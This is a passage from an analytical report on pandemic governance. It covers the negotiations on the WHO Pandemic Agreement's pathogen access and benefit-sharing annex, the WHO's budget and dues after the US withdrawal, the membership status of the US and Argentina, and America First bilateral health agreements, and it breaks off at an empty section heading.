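The model has two weaknesses. First, no influenza pandemic has begun since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver, or whether their governments would let them. Second, the model relies on companies needing virus samples. Most influenza vaccine makers need a physical virus to grow, and they return to the WHO's network every year for new strains, so they have a lasting reason to stay on good terms with it. A company making an mRNA vaccine can start from a downloaded genetic sequence. If the sequence is freely available, the company doesn't need a sample and has no obvious reason to sign a contract.

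### From a sample to a contract

Suppose that a hospital laboratory finds an unknown virus in several patients with pneumonia. Under the plans that governments have been discussing, the following would happen:

1. The country identifies the virus and assesses whether it could cause a pandemic.
2. It notifies the WHO.
3. It makes samples available through an authorized laboratory, and the genetic sequence through an authorized database.
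4. The samples and the sequence receive a permanent identifier, so that others can trace where they go.
5. A manufacturer that takes part in the system signs a contract with the WHO, ideally long before the outbreak.
6. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, the manufacturer supplies the WHO with the agreed share of its vaccines, tests or treatments. These go to countries according to risk and need.

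Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that governments were moving towards agreement on the first four steps at their September 2026 meeting. His account comes from Third World Network, which sides with developing countries, but it is the most detailed of that round. Governments had not agreed whether any of these steps would be compulsory.

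Countries also disagreed about how soon to report a pathogen. Many developed countries wanted a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying one with pandemic potential. The European Union feared that a government might otherwise withhold a discovery on the grounds that it posed no immediate danger. Other countries replied that researchers might find such a pathogen in wildlife in a remote area, where it posed no risk of infecting people, and wanted to assess the risk before notifying anyone.

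Governments disagreed even about how to define the pathogens the system would cover. They accepted that the definition would combine a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones. Most developed countries wanted it to "include" these two groups, which would leave room for others, while many developing countries wanted it to be "comprised of" them, which would not. Under a closed definition, each country would know exactly what it had to share, but an unforeseen threat would be more likely to fall outside the system.

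The treaty gives developing countries some protection by requiring all parts of PABS to start operating at the same time. These countries would not have to begin sharing pathogens while rich countries were still working out the benefits.

### What a share of production would provide

Article 12 sets a target for each participating manufacturer to make 20 per cent of its production available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer must donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices.

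If participating companies make 500 million vaccine doses a month, the target is to make 100 million of them available to the WHO. At least 50 million of these are donated, and the WHO can buy up to 50 million more. Only the donation is a firm minimum, because the treaty allows "flexibility" over the rest, depending on the company. If companies that make 200 million of the 500 million doses stay out of the system, the target falls to 60 million, with at least 30 million donated.

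At two doses per person, 100 million doses are enough for 50 million people. The 92 poorer economies that COVAX served with donors' money have roughly 4 billion people. Vaccinating a fifth of those people, as COVAX first planned, would take 1.6 billion doses. At this rate, that would take 16 months if these economies received all of the WHO's share and nothing else. The share would protect health workers and some of the most vulnerable people, but not give poorer countries anything close to equal access.

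The treaty's main advantage over COVAX is that the WHO would receive doses from the first months onward, because it is promised a share of "real time" production. COVAX had to wait behind rich countries' orders. At an assumed price of 5 dollars each, 50 million reserved doses a month would cost 250 million dollars, and the treaty provides no assured source for that money.

As with COVAX, governments could still stop the deliveries, because the contracts would bind only companies. Article 12 does require the annex to include provisions to "facilitate the manufacture and export" of the products. A promise by governments to exempt the WHO's share from export limits would close the largest gap in the system, but it would be one of the hardest promises to keep during a severe wave at home.

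The full 20 per cent share applies only in a pandemic emergency. For an ordinary emergency of international concern, the treaty requires the annex only to include "options" for access to products. The 20 per cent target would therefore not have applied to the Ebola outbreak of 2026, even if the treaty had been in force and a vaccine had existed. According to Ramakrishnan, some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause outbreaks below the level of a pandemic, but would not promise products during those outbreaks. One delegate from a developing country told him that without benefits at early stages, they could not accept a duty to share.

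### Who should control the data

The deepest disagreement is about what a company must do before it can use a sequence. The Africa Group, which negotiates for most African countries, has proposed what it calls a federated model. Under this model, samples and data would stay with the country or region that provided them (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A manufacturer would need an access agreement with that country or regional centre, as well as a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

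Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries, which favour easier access, were asking for anonymous access to genetic sequences. Anonymous access makes it difficult to attach obligations to the use of a sequence. A company could download the data, develop a vaccine and owe the WHO nothing, because it had signed nothing and nobody could show where its data came from. According to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026), South Africa's representative told the Assembly in May 2026 that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex".

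Many developing countries outside Africa agree. Pakistan and India, speaking for their regions in November 2026, asked for access and benefits to be on an equal footing. Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, a cross-regional alliance, said no country wanted its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity". Their distrust is understandable after the vaccine shortage of 2021 and the flight bans over Omicron. A government that expects similar treatment in the next pandemic has little to gain from sharing a sample early unless the system offers it something in return.

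The main argument for open access to sequences is speed. Once the first SARS-CoV-2 sequence was public, researchers designed a test within days, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design in about two days. A company that first had to negotiate with a national authority might have lost weeks. Scientists also need to compare sequences from many countries to see how a virus is changing, which is harder if each country or region keeps its data under its own terms. European countries with large pharmaceutical industries add that compulsory benefit-sharing could discourage companies from investing in research.

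Viruses cross borders, which is a further difficulty for the federated model. Thailand confirmed a COVID-19 case two days after the first sequence became public, and could have provided a sequence of its own. The country where an outbreak begins may therefore have sole control of the data for only a few days. Pakistan's representative answered that availability "somewhere" is not the same as lawful and traceable access under agreed rules. That is true, but it will not persuade a company that already has the data it needs.

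The need for speed is a stronger reason to avoid negotiating contracts during an outbreak than to avoid contracts altogether. Companies could sign standard contracts in advance and then have immediate access. Access can also be fast without being anonymous. GISAID, a database that holds millions of SARS-CoV-2 sequences, requires users to register and accept its terms, and scientists used it throughout the pandemic. A shared database with registered users and contracts signed beforehand would therefore address most concerns about speed and let the WHO see who had used the data.

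It would not by itself make a company sign if the company could get the same sequence elsewhere. To get companies to sign, governments would probably have to make participation a condition of something companies want, such as research money or purchase contracts. Article 9 gives governments an opening to do this, but countries with large pharmaceutical industries would have to use it. Companies might also bypass the system through the separate specimen-sharing agreements that the United States has been signing with individual countries.

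### The talks in 2026

The working group on the annex began meeting in July 2025 and had until May 2026 to finish. In March 2026 it extended its sixth meeting to 1 May. KBC's *WHO members extend pandemic pact talks* reported that negotiators were still discussing what counted as a benefit, how the contracts would work and who would govern the system, which were most of the central questions. On 19 May the Assembly gave the group another year, with the option of a special session if it finished earlier.

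High-level appeals have had little visible effect. In June, an open letter from WHO (2026), written jointly from Geneva and Brasília, urged the leaders of the G7, the G20 and the BRICS countries to help complete the annex. United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), the final draft of a declaration for a leaders' meeting on 25 September, only looked forward to "a timely conclusion". Tedros told negotiators in November that they needed a system that worked and that they could strengthen later, not a perfect one, but Ramakrishnan reports that some delegations thought the stakes were too high to rush.

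The ninth meeting ran from 2 to 13 November 2026 and also ended without an agreed annex. The delegates had made "significant progress" on access and benefits, according to an agency report carried by the French news site Boursorama (2026). They planned three more sessions, in January, February and March 2027, so that the Assembly could adopt the annex that May.

Under Article 31, the treaty opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex, which on this timetable means May 2027 at the earliest. It then needs 60 ratifications and takes effect 30 days after the 60th. The WHO's tobacco convention needed 40 ratifications and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after Tedros declared COVID-19 an emergency. Helen Clark, the Independent Panel's co-chair, gave a similar estimate in May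 2026 and warned that "the longer it drags on, the harder it gets".

The delay also affects the parts of the treaty that are no longer in dispute. Under the resolution that WHO members passed with the treaty (WHO, 2025), the working group must finish the annex before it prepares the supply network or the rules of the conference. If a pandemic emergency begins before the treaty is in force, the resolution only urges governments to follow the relevant provisions voluntarily.

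Developing countries may nevertheless have been right to accept that the treaty would not open for signature until the annex was finished. If it had opened in 2025, governments could have brought its duties on prevention and surveillance into force before they finished negotiating the promise of vaccines. Waiting for the annex preserved developing countries' bargaining power, at the risk that no country benefits from the treaty for years.

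### A framework that can grow, or a weak treaty

Supporters of the treaty can point to international agreements that began modestly. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained few specific duties, but two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of chemicals that destroy ozone. The Pandemic Agreement allows for similar growth because its conference can adopt annexes, amendments and protocols. Regular meetings will also keep the subject on governments' agendas after public attention fades. Adopting the agreement with no votes against it was also an achievement while the WHO's largest donor was leaving.

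The treaty's rules allow this growth but do little to bring it about. If consensus fails, three-quarters of the parties voting can adopt an amendment, but amendments bind only the parties that accept them, and protocols bind only the states that join them. Governments can also enter reservations compatible with the treaty's purpose or, after two years as parties, withdraw with a year's notice. The Pandemic Agreement also lacks the American support that helped strengthen the ozone agreements, when the United States was a leading producer of the chemicals they limited.

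The treaty text adopted in 2025 gives the WHO more coordinating work but hardly any authority. The WHO cannot inspect an outbreak, compel a government to share vaccines or collect money from the parties. The annex could add one important power, an enforceable contractual claim on companies' output, which would give the WHO its own supply of products to distribute. It has had such claims only for influenza. Governments have been unable to settle how many companies would sign the contracts and whether companies could get the pathogen data without signing.

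## The WHO's budget and the new bodies set up beside it

Neither the amended regulations nor the Pandemic Agreement gave the WHO guaranteed new income. Governments dealt with its budget separately and agreed in 2022 to a large increase in the compulsory dues they pay it.

### Dues and earmarked gifts

The World Health Assembly sets the WHO's priorities when it approves a budget every two years, but the WHO still has to find most of the money. It can spend assessed contributions, which depend mainly on the size of each member's economy, on anything in the budget, but these made up just 16 per cent of the approved budget for 2020–21. According to the WHO, donors tied 87 per cent of voluntary contributions to particular programmes and deadlines in 2022–23, and let the WHO decide how to spend only 6.6 per cent. A small group of donors therefore decided which priorities got funding, although every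 member had an equal vote in setting them.

The WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that by March 2025, the part of the budget that includes most disease programmes had received or expected 108 per cent of its approved amount. The part for health emergencies had 62 per cent, the lowest of any, less than two years after the end of the COVID-19 emergency. The WHO could not move the surplus because donors had specified its use. It gave emergency work a large share of its unrestricted money but did not have enough of it to close the gap.

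Earmarking gives donors' parliaments a way to check what they have paid for. Higher dues weaken that control, and Medical Xpress (2022) reported that governments expected reforms in return for them, including more transparency.

### The rise in dues

Tedros already wanted higher dues when he first ran for Director-General in 2017, but that year the Assembly approved a rise of only 3 per cent. In January 2021, a year into the pandemic, the WHO's Executive Board set up a working group on dues, led by Björn Kümmel, a German health official. The Independent Panel asked for dues to cover two-thirds of the base budget, which pays for the WHO's regular work and excludes emergency appeals and polio eradication. The working group settled on half. The Assembly adopted its recommendations on 24 May 2022, with 2030–31 as the deadline for reaching that target, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly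 agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO* (2022). Down To Earth's *Countries agree to sustainably finance WHO amid COVID-19 pandemic* put the cost to members at about 600 million dollars a year.

This is the clearest case of the pandemic strengthening the WHO. As with the regulations after SARS, officials had identified the problem and the remedy years earlier, and the crisis brought agreement.

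Governments also carried out the first two steps, raising dues by 20 per cent for 2024–25 and by another 20 per cent for 2026–27. They approved the second rise on the day they adopted the Pandemic Agreement. The first rise was worth about 200 million dollars over two years, and the WHO set aside almost half of it for its country offices. PAHO's *Regional Consultation on the Programme Budget 2026–2027 of the World Health Organization* (2024) projected 229.6 million from the second. After the United States announced that it was leaving, eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* put the figure at 90 million a year, or 180 million over the two years.

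The US exit cancelled most of the gain. The table uses the WHO's figures for 2024–25, and the figures for the other years are calculated from those using the two rises of 20 per cent.

| Two-year budget | Dues including the US share | Dues without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | about 957 million dollars | – |
| 2024–25 | 1,148 million | 887 million |
| 2026–27 | about 1,378 million | about 1,065 million |

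The two rises should have increased dues by 44 per cent. Without the United States, the WHO can expect only about 11 per cent more than in 2022–23, and inflation has probably used up most of that.

Estimates of the WHO's progress towards the target differ. Anderson (2025), in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*, reported that dues would make up 40 per cent of the 2026–27 base budget of 4.2 billion dollars, but dues of 1,065 million dollars are only about a quarter of that. They would have been a fifth if the WHO had not also cut the budget. The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, a think tank commentary from May 2026, says the share had fallen to 17 per cent, which probably compares dues with the WHO's whole income. It also says that donors now tightly earmark 91 per cent of their gifts, so the rest of the WHO's income has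 become less flexible.

Some members also pay late or not at all. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the collection rate was about 70 per cent in 2026 and that members still owed more than 184 million dollars for 2025. A member that falls too far behind can lose its vote in the Assembly, as nine had, but this penalty matters little to a government that is leaving the WHO.

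### What the US exit cost

The United States had provided about a fifth of the WHO's operating budget, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The country blamed the WHO's handling of COVID-19, gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. Its notice ended several agreements for voluntary contributions, which cost the WHO 259 million dollars it had not yet spent, including 100 million for emergency operations. By May 2025 the WHO was 317 million dollars short for that year's salaries. It restricted travel and stopped replacing staff who retired, but these and other savings covered less than half of the shortfall.

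The Secretariat cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, from 5.3 billion dollars to 4.2 billion, which is about 15 per cent below the approved budget for 2024–25. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) recorded a 14 per cent cut in its own base budget, and Anderson reported that headquarters would lose nearly a quarter. In all, 2,507 people had left the WHO by 13 March 2026, including 1,232 who left because it had abolished their posts. Sassmannshausen reported that the reduction would reach nearly a quarter of the staff by mid-2026.

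The cuts moved the balance within the WHO away from its Geneva headquarters. The Center for Global Development expected headquarters' share of the staff to fall by 2.5 per cent by June 2026, and the shares of the regional and country offices to rise. It thinks this is a mistake because the WHO is better than anyone else at outbreak warning and global leadership. Many poorer countries would disagree, since they rely on the WHO's local offices for practical help.

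Emergency work suffered badly. The Contingency Fund for Emergencies held less than 20 million dollars in May 2026, under a fifth of its target, as the new Ebola epidemic began. The WHO's emergency operations were another 553 million dollars short. The independent committee overseeing its emergencies programme warned that governments risked repeating their mistake of letting such work decline after the 2008 financial crisis.

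Other donors filled part of the gap. Devex's *WHO grapples with deepening funding shortfall* reported in 2025 that the reduced budget for 2026–27 was short by 1.8 billion dollars, or about 43 per cent. By May 2026 the shortfall had fallen to 420 million, or 10 per cent. Governments and other donors had pledged 170 million at the 2025 Assembly. China promised 500 million over five years, though it was unclear whether that included its higher dues. China now pays the most in dues but is still far from a leading voluntary donor, according to Boursorama's *OMS* (2026). Tedros told the Executive Board in February 2026 that the WHO would have been "in a far worse situation" without the rise in dues (UN News, 2026). He also said that emergency preparedness and work on drug-resistant infections remained underfunded.

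Nobody replaced the United States, however. The remaining 10 per cent is a share of a budget that the WHO had already cut by 1.1 billion dollars. In 2025 the WHO spent 3.4 billion and received 3.1 billion. In CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO*, Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and one of seven candidates to succeed Tedros, calls the US exit "not a total disaster" because the WHO still has about as much money as before the pandemic. He wants dues to cover more than half of the budget and says this would cost members less than 100 million dollars in total. That looks far too low, because raising dues from about 1,065 million to half of 4.2 billion would cost members roughly another 500 million a year.

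### The Pandemic Fund and the regional bodies

Governments also put pandemic funding into organizations other than the WHO. The largest new global one is the Pandemic Fund, which the G20 countries promoted and the World Bank launched in 2022. It pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff in low- and middle-income countries. The World Bank holds the money and hosts the secretariat. On the board, donor governments have nine votes in total, as do governments eligible for grants, while foundations have one and civil society groups two. The WHO leads the panel that assesses applications but has no vote on the board.

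The fund raised about 2 billion dollars at the start and began seeking another 2 billion in 2024. By May 2026 it had granted 1.4 billion to 128 countries, according to a summary of *WHO Director-General's opening remarks at the 79th World Health Assembly high-level welcome* (2026). The fund is the closest thing to the financing facility that the Independent Panel wanted, but the panel wanted at least 5 billion dollars a year.

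In September 2021 the European Commission created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) as one of its own departments, with a planned budget of 6 billion euros for 2022 to 2027. HERA assesses threats, supports research, and buys and stockpiles medical products. In 2023 the Commission signed contracts with manufacturers to keep capacity ready to make up to 325 million vaccine doses a year. If EU governments activate special emergency rules, the Commission can also buy supplies on their behalf.

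African governments strengthened the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), which had opened in 2017. In 2022 the African Union gave it more autonomy, and its head can now declare a continental health emergency. Jean Kaseya, who leads the agency, first used this power on 13 August 2024, one day before Tedros declared mpox a global emergency; Kaseya's declaration was also over mpox. During the COVID-19 pandemic the African Union had set up a trust to buy vaccines, which ordered 220 million Johnson & Johnson doses with an option on 180 million more. The union wants African factories to make 60 per cent of the vaccines used on the continent by 2040.

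### Fragmentation, regional centralization or a division of labour

The WHO itself considers the system fragmented. Its *Reforming the global health architecture* lists duplication, competition and misaligned priorities among the system's faults. Each additional funder can mean another application, another set of conditions and another report for a health ministry with few staff. Organizations also compete for the same donors, which becomes more harmful as aid shrinks. Bruce Aylward, a senior WHO official, presented estimates that health aid could fall by 55 per cent from its pandemic peak by 2030, according to UA.News' *By 2030, health assistance could fall 55% from the pandemic peak*. In 2026 the Pandemic Fund had more than a billion dollars in grants, while the WHO's contingency fund was nearly empty. The Pandemic Fund pays for long-term preparation and the contingency fund pays for the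 first days of a response, so the WHO could not simply use one in place of the other.

Governments in Europe and Africa, though, did centralize some authority and money regionally. The pandemic led EU governments to give the Commission a bigger role in buying and producing medical products, a role they have never given the WHO. Regional bodies have fewer members, which usually have more interests in common, and the EU can also pass binding law. But a region that can supply itself has less need for a global scheme. In the next shortage, HERA could be a stronger competitor for vaccines than any single European government was in 2020, and vaccine nationalism would then continue on a larger scale. African countries would be less able to compete because they still import most of their vaccines.

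The third view is that the new bodies do things the WHO does badly or was never meant to do. The World Bank is better at managing large funds, and the Independent Panel thought the WHO should usually leave buying and delivery to others. Donors might also never have given the WHO the money they gave the Pandemic Fund. Overlapping organizations can cooperate, as the WHO and Africa CDC did when they drew up a joint plan for the Ebola epidemic of 2026. Their two declarations over mpox duplicated each other, but a second body able to raise the alarm would have been valuable if the WHO had hesitated as it did in 2014.

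The Pandemic Fund best fits a division of labour, because it finances work on which the WHO advises. HERA is mainly an example of regional centralization. Africa CDC overlaps most with the WHO, whose African office also supports governments in outbreaks. A division of labour also needs a way to decide who does what when responsibilities overlap, but no organization has the authority to decide that for all the others.

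### The reform process of 2026

On 22 May 2026 the Assembly decided to start a joint process on reforming this system, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. A task force of up to 25 members is to propose how to clarify roles, improve coordination and match funding more closely to countries' own plans. Fourteen members represent governments, and the others come from the World Bank, UN bodies including the WHO, and separate organizations such as Gavi and the Pandemic Fund. One seat is for a regional health organization, but there is no name for it on the WHO's published list. The co-chairs are from China and Germany. Kümmel, the German co-chair, led the working group on dues.

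The task force cannot decide anything itself, and the Assembly barred it from proposing the most obvious remedies. Under its terms, the process will "propose neither revisions to organizational mandates nor specific mergers or consolidations". The Center for Global Development says this restriction was missing from the versions discussed in February and April, and suspects late lobbying. The Wellcome Trust, a large health research foundation, argued for letting the task force propose mergers, and Belgium's delegate asked for a reform that was "not just cosmetic", according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Advances Global Health Architecture Reform Amidst Questions*. The restriction has a practical purpose, since organizations that feared abolition might have refused to take part, and only their own governing bodies can change their mandates. But the task force must now reduce duplication without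 proposing that any particular organization give up its role.

Governments also want different things from the reform. Wealthier countries put more weight on efficiency, while many poorer ones want more control over how donors spend money in their countries. African governments asked for stronger regional coordination, and Pakistan warned against letting a leaner WHO do less for countries. Diplomatic Courier noted that Brazil, China, India and Indonesia had not signed a political declaration on the reform in April.

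Few of these demands would centralize more authority in Geneva. A stated principle of the process is that decisions should be made as close as possible to the countries and regions they affect, and Tedros told the Assembly that the WHO would hand tasks outside its core role to other organizations.

The task force met on 16 and 17 November to finish an interim report, which the Executive Board will consider in January 2027. The task force's final proposals are due at the Assembly in May, where governments must also choose Tedros's successor and decide on the next rise in dues.

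## The departure of the United States and its bilateral health agreements

Governments are now discussing the reform of global health without the United States, which used to pay the most for it. The United States declared its exit from the WHO complete on 22 January 2026. The WHO has not accepted this, and it has also avoided deciding whether Argentina has left. The US government has signed health agreements with individual countries, offering aid and asking for pathogen samples and data in return.

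### Two attempts to leave

President Trump first tried to take the United States out of the WHO during the pandemic. He suspended funding in April 2020 and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 6 July. Withdrawal required a year's notice, so it had not taken effect when Joe Biden retracted the notice on 20 January 2021, his first day as president. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed an order to withdraw. The United Nations, which keeps the WHO's founding treaty, received the new notice two days later.

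The order appears in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025). It says that the WHO mishandled COVID-19 and other crises, failed to adopt "urgently needed reforms", could not show that it was independent of its members' political influence, and demanded "unfairly onerous payments". The order halted American funding, recalled American staff and told officials to find other partners to take over the WHO's work. A year later, Rubio and Kennedy added in *Joint Statement* that the WHO had pursued an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests".

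The criticism of the early response to COVID-19 was partly justified, but the complaint about money is much weaker. The order says that China contributes nearly 90 per cent less than the United States. That is roughly right only if voluntary gifts are counted, because China's compulsory dues were well over half of the American ones. According to HHS's *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the United States had recently paid an average of 111 million dollars a year in dues and given about 570 million voluntarily. The government could therefore have stopped more than four-fifths of its payments while remaining a member. The complaint about reform is also awkward, because the same order pulled American negotiators out of the Pandemic Agreement talks.

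### Is the United States still a member?

The WHO constitution has no exit clause. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) describes a report in which Tedros says the drafters deliberately left one out because they wanted every country to belong. The only exception they had in mind was for a member that could not accept a change to the constitution.

The US Congress disliked this. When it approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the organization's current fiscal year". President Truman joined on that condition. The Assembly accepted it unanimously, and no other member has such a right.

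The United States gave the notice but did not pay. The State Department said it would make no payments before leaving because the WHO's failures had already cost American taxpayers too much, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026). The government also denies that the 1948 condition requires payment. In his report, Tedros asked members to consider which year counts as the "current" one and whether the United States must pay before its exit can take effect.

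Just Security's legal analysis, *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, concludes that the United States has not legally left because it must pay first. It cites the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who said in 1947 that withdrawing included an obligation to pay for the current year, so as not to upset the WHO's finances. His statement is good evidence that the United States owes the money, but weaker evidence that the exit is void without payment, because the 1948 text does not specify what happens if the country leaves in debt.

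It is unclear whether American law lets the president leave the WHO without Congress. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, argues in Fortune's *United States fully withdraws from WHO* (2026) that the country joined through an act of Congress and needs another to leave. That act, passed in 1948, provides for withdrawal but does not say who decides on it. The question may never reach a court. Gostin noted in January that nobody had sued and that Congress had made no move to stop the president.

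Estimates of the American debt to the WHO range from 133 million dollars to about 280 million. Tedros's report gives the WHO's figure as 260.6 million, or 130.3 million for each of 2024 and 2025. CIDRAP and several others give 278 million for the same two years. The difference may be due to exchange rates, because the WHO bills its largest contributors half in dollars and half in Swiss francs, and the franc rose sharply against the dollar in 2025. Just Security gives a total of at least 133 million, based on about 65 million a year, half of the WHO's annual figure. The WHO's *Statement of Account* (2020) lists American dues for 2019 in two columns of about 59 million each, so Just Security probably counted only one of the two currencies.

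In February 2026 the WHO's Executive Board left the matter to the Assembly. On 21 May an Assembly committee agreed, without debate, to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the United States still had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025. Only members can vote, so the decision implies that the United States has not left, as Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, concluded in Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Others accept the United States' declaration that it has left. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2017), an overview that the American health research group keeps up to date, now counts 193 members instead of 194.

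When the Soviet Union and several of its allies announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving the WHO, it listed them as "inactive" members. They came back after Stalin's death and paid 5 per cent of the dues they had missed, according to Think Global Health's *The WHO Could Mend Its U.S. Breakup by Playing the Waiting Game*. Treating the United States the same way could let a future president resume membership without having to rejoin. The article says rejoining would require approval by two-thirds of the Senate, but this may exaggerate the obstacle, because Congress approved membership in 1948 by a joint resolution, which needs only a majority in each house.

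In practice the United States has left the WHO. Its delegates no longer attend the Assembly, and it has ended or suspended hundreds of joint activities. Some contact may continue. American government scientists took part in the WHO's 2025 meeting to choose the strains for the next influenza vaccine, and in January 2026 HHS was considering sending them again. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the country had every right to leave but wants it to keep using the WHO system that scans public sources for signs of outbreaks, because building another would be very difficult. Some US states are seeking partnerships with the WHO on their own.

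### Argentina

Argentina never reserved a right to leave the WHO. President Javier Milei's government announced its withdrawal in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump's order, and also blamed the WHO's handling of the pandemic. It notified the United Nations on 17 March. The WHO would lose little money, since Argentina's dues were about 4.1 million dollars a year. But the WHO had never formally accepted a member's departure, and Tedros's report advised the Assembly not to accept Argentina's.

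Paraguay proposed that the Assembly recognize Argentina's withdrawal, while a group led by Norway wanted to leave the question open. They compromised on 22 May 2026. The Assembly "noted" Argentina's letter, said that the WHO would always welcome the country's full cooperation, and resolved that "it is not considered that any further action at this stage is desirable". TAG24's *Argentina takes another big step in WHO withdrawal* points out that members used exactly the same language about the Soviet bloc in 1950.

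Commentators disagree about whether the resolution recognized Argentina's withdrawal. Petrie-Flom Center's *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026) says that the Assembly "formally acknowledged" it, while Sassmannshausen's *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reports that the Assembly did not recognize it. Sassmannshausen's reading fits the text better, because taking note of a letter does not mean accepting its legal effect, and delegates had a draft before them that would have accepted it. Burci expects the United Nations to keep listing both countries as members. Argentina intends to stay in PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, according to Health Policy Watch's *Argentina Says It’s Not Withdrawing From Pan American Health Organization*.

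### The America First Global Health Strategy

On 18 September 2025 the US government published its America First Global Health Strategy, under which it signs a memorandum of understanding with each country that receives American health aid. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), which tracks the agreements, describes them as plans for 2026 to 2030. American aid declines over that period, and the partner country promises to spend more of its own money on health. The plans cover disease surveillance, laboratories, medical supplies, health workers and data systems.

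Kenya signed the first agreement on 4 December 2025. In January 2026 Gostin thought it unlikely that the United States would reach agreements with more than a couple of dozen countries. By the end of September it had 35, according to *Despite The Deadline, US Bilateral Health Deals Not Ready For Implementation* (Cullinan, 2026). The US government had committed about 14 billion dollars, or 2.8 billion a year, which is more than the WHO's base budget of 2.1 billion a year. Most of this money replaces earlier grants from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the administration closed in 2025, and from the American programme against AIDS.

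The agreements were due to take effect on 1 April 2026. That would have left most countries only weeks to draw up complicated budgets, so the State Department provided temporary funding and moved the start to 1 October. On 30 September the plans were still not ready, and countries had two more days to submit budgets, staffing charts and purchasing plans. In early November KFF expected implementation "later this year". The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, where the Ebola epidemic of 2026 began, had both signed before the outbreak, but the new arrangements were not yet working when this first major emergency came.

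### What the agreements say about specimens and data

Few of the texts are public. The State Department posted five online on 13 March 2026 and removed them within days. Two more were leaked. Human Rights Watch examined these seven agreements, which the United States had signed with Ethiopia, Kenya, Liberia, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda. All except those with Kenya and Liberia refer to separate arrangements under which the country must share samples and data on pathogens with epidemic potential to keep its health funding.

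Governments have not published those separate arrangements, so their terms are known mainly from drafts and press reports. According to *Washington lines up slew of health deals* (Nyabiage, 2026), a country must give American authorities physical samples and genetic sequences within five days of detecting a potential outbreak, and the commitment lasts 25 years. A draft template that the journalist Emily Bass published does not guarantee the country fair access to vaccines, tests or treatments that companies develop from its samples.

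Human Rights Watch found no clause in the agreements that would stop the US government from passing health data to American pharmaceutical companies without patients' consent. The agreements also let the United States monitor health systems closely, in some cases with unannounced inspections, to check that clinics obey an American ban on using foreign aid for abortions. A country that fails to supply the required data could lose all its funding with 180 days' notice.

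The table compares these terms with PABS, the pathogen-sharing system that governments are negotiating at the WHO.

| | US agreements | Planned PABS system |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Samples and sequences within five days of detection | Not agreed |
| Duration | 25 years for sharing | Open-ended, but a country can leave the treaty after two years, with a year's notice |
| What the country receives | Health aid, planned for 2026 to 2030 | A claim, together with other countries, on vaccines, tests and treatments that companies supply to the WHO |
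| Guaranteed products | None in the draft template | At least 10 per cent of participating companies' production, donated to the WHO in a pandemic emergency |

The most troubling part for the partner countries is that they would owe samples for about 20 years after the planned aid ends. Unless they can end the sharing arrangement early, they will have little left to bargain with when they ask for the aid to continue.

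### The case for the agreements

The five-day limit improves on the existing rules. The International Health Regulations require a government to report a dangerous outbreak quickly but not to hand over samples, and Tedros had to ask President Xi for them in person in January 2020. Earlier that month, a five-day deadline would have given foreign scientists the new coronavirus's genome several days sooner. The bilateral agreements also already exist, while PABS has no agreed text.

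The bilateral agreements would not have helped in Wuhan, because China does not receive American health aid and has no reason to sign one. Gostin said that many emerging viruses are first spotted in China. The agreements may improve warning of outbreaks in much of Africa, but while the United States stays outside the WHO's networks, it will find it hard to monitor countries that have not signed.

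Supporters also say that direct agreements are easier to enforce. The US government pays the partner government instead of going through an international body or an aid contractor, so each side knows who is responsible if a clinic runs out of medicine. The United States can also reduce payments to a government that breaks its promises, whereas the WHO cannot penalize anyone for withholding information. But the threat works only against countries that need the money, and carrying it out would harm patients who had no part in the decision.

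Co-financing may be the strongest argument for the agreements. Brad Smith, who oversees the strategy at the State Department, says that the 35 countries have promised to raise their own health spending by more than 10 billion dollars. Nigeria is to receive nearly 2.1 billion dollars and contribute 3 billion. The United States pays three-quarters of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's 1.2-billion-dollar agreement. Many African leaders had long wanted to depend less on donors, and a five-year schedule gives finance ministries more warning than the sudden cuts of 2025 did. But KFF cautions that it is not always clear whether a country's contribution is new money or includes existing spending. If much of it is existing spending, total health spending could fall as American aid declines.

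### The case against them

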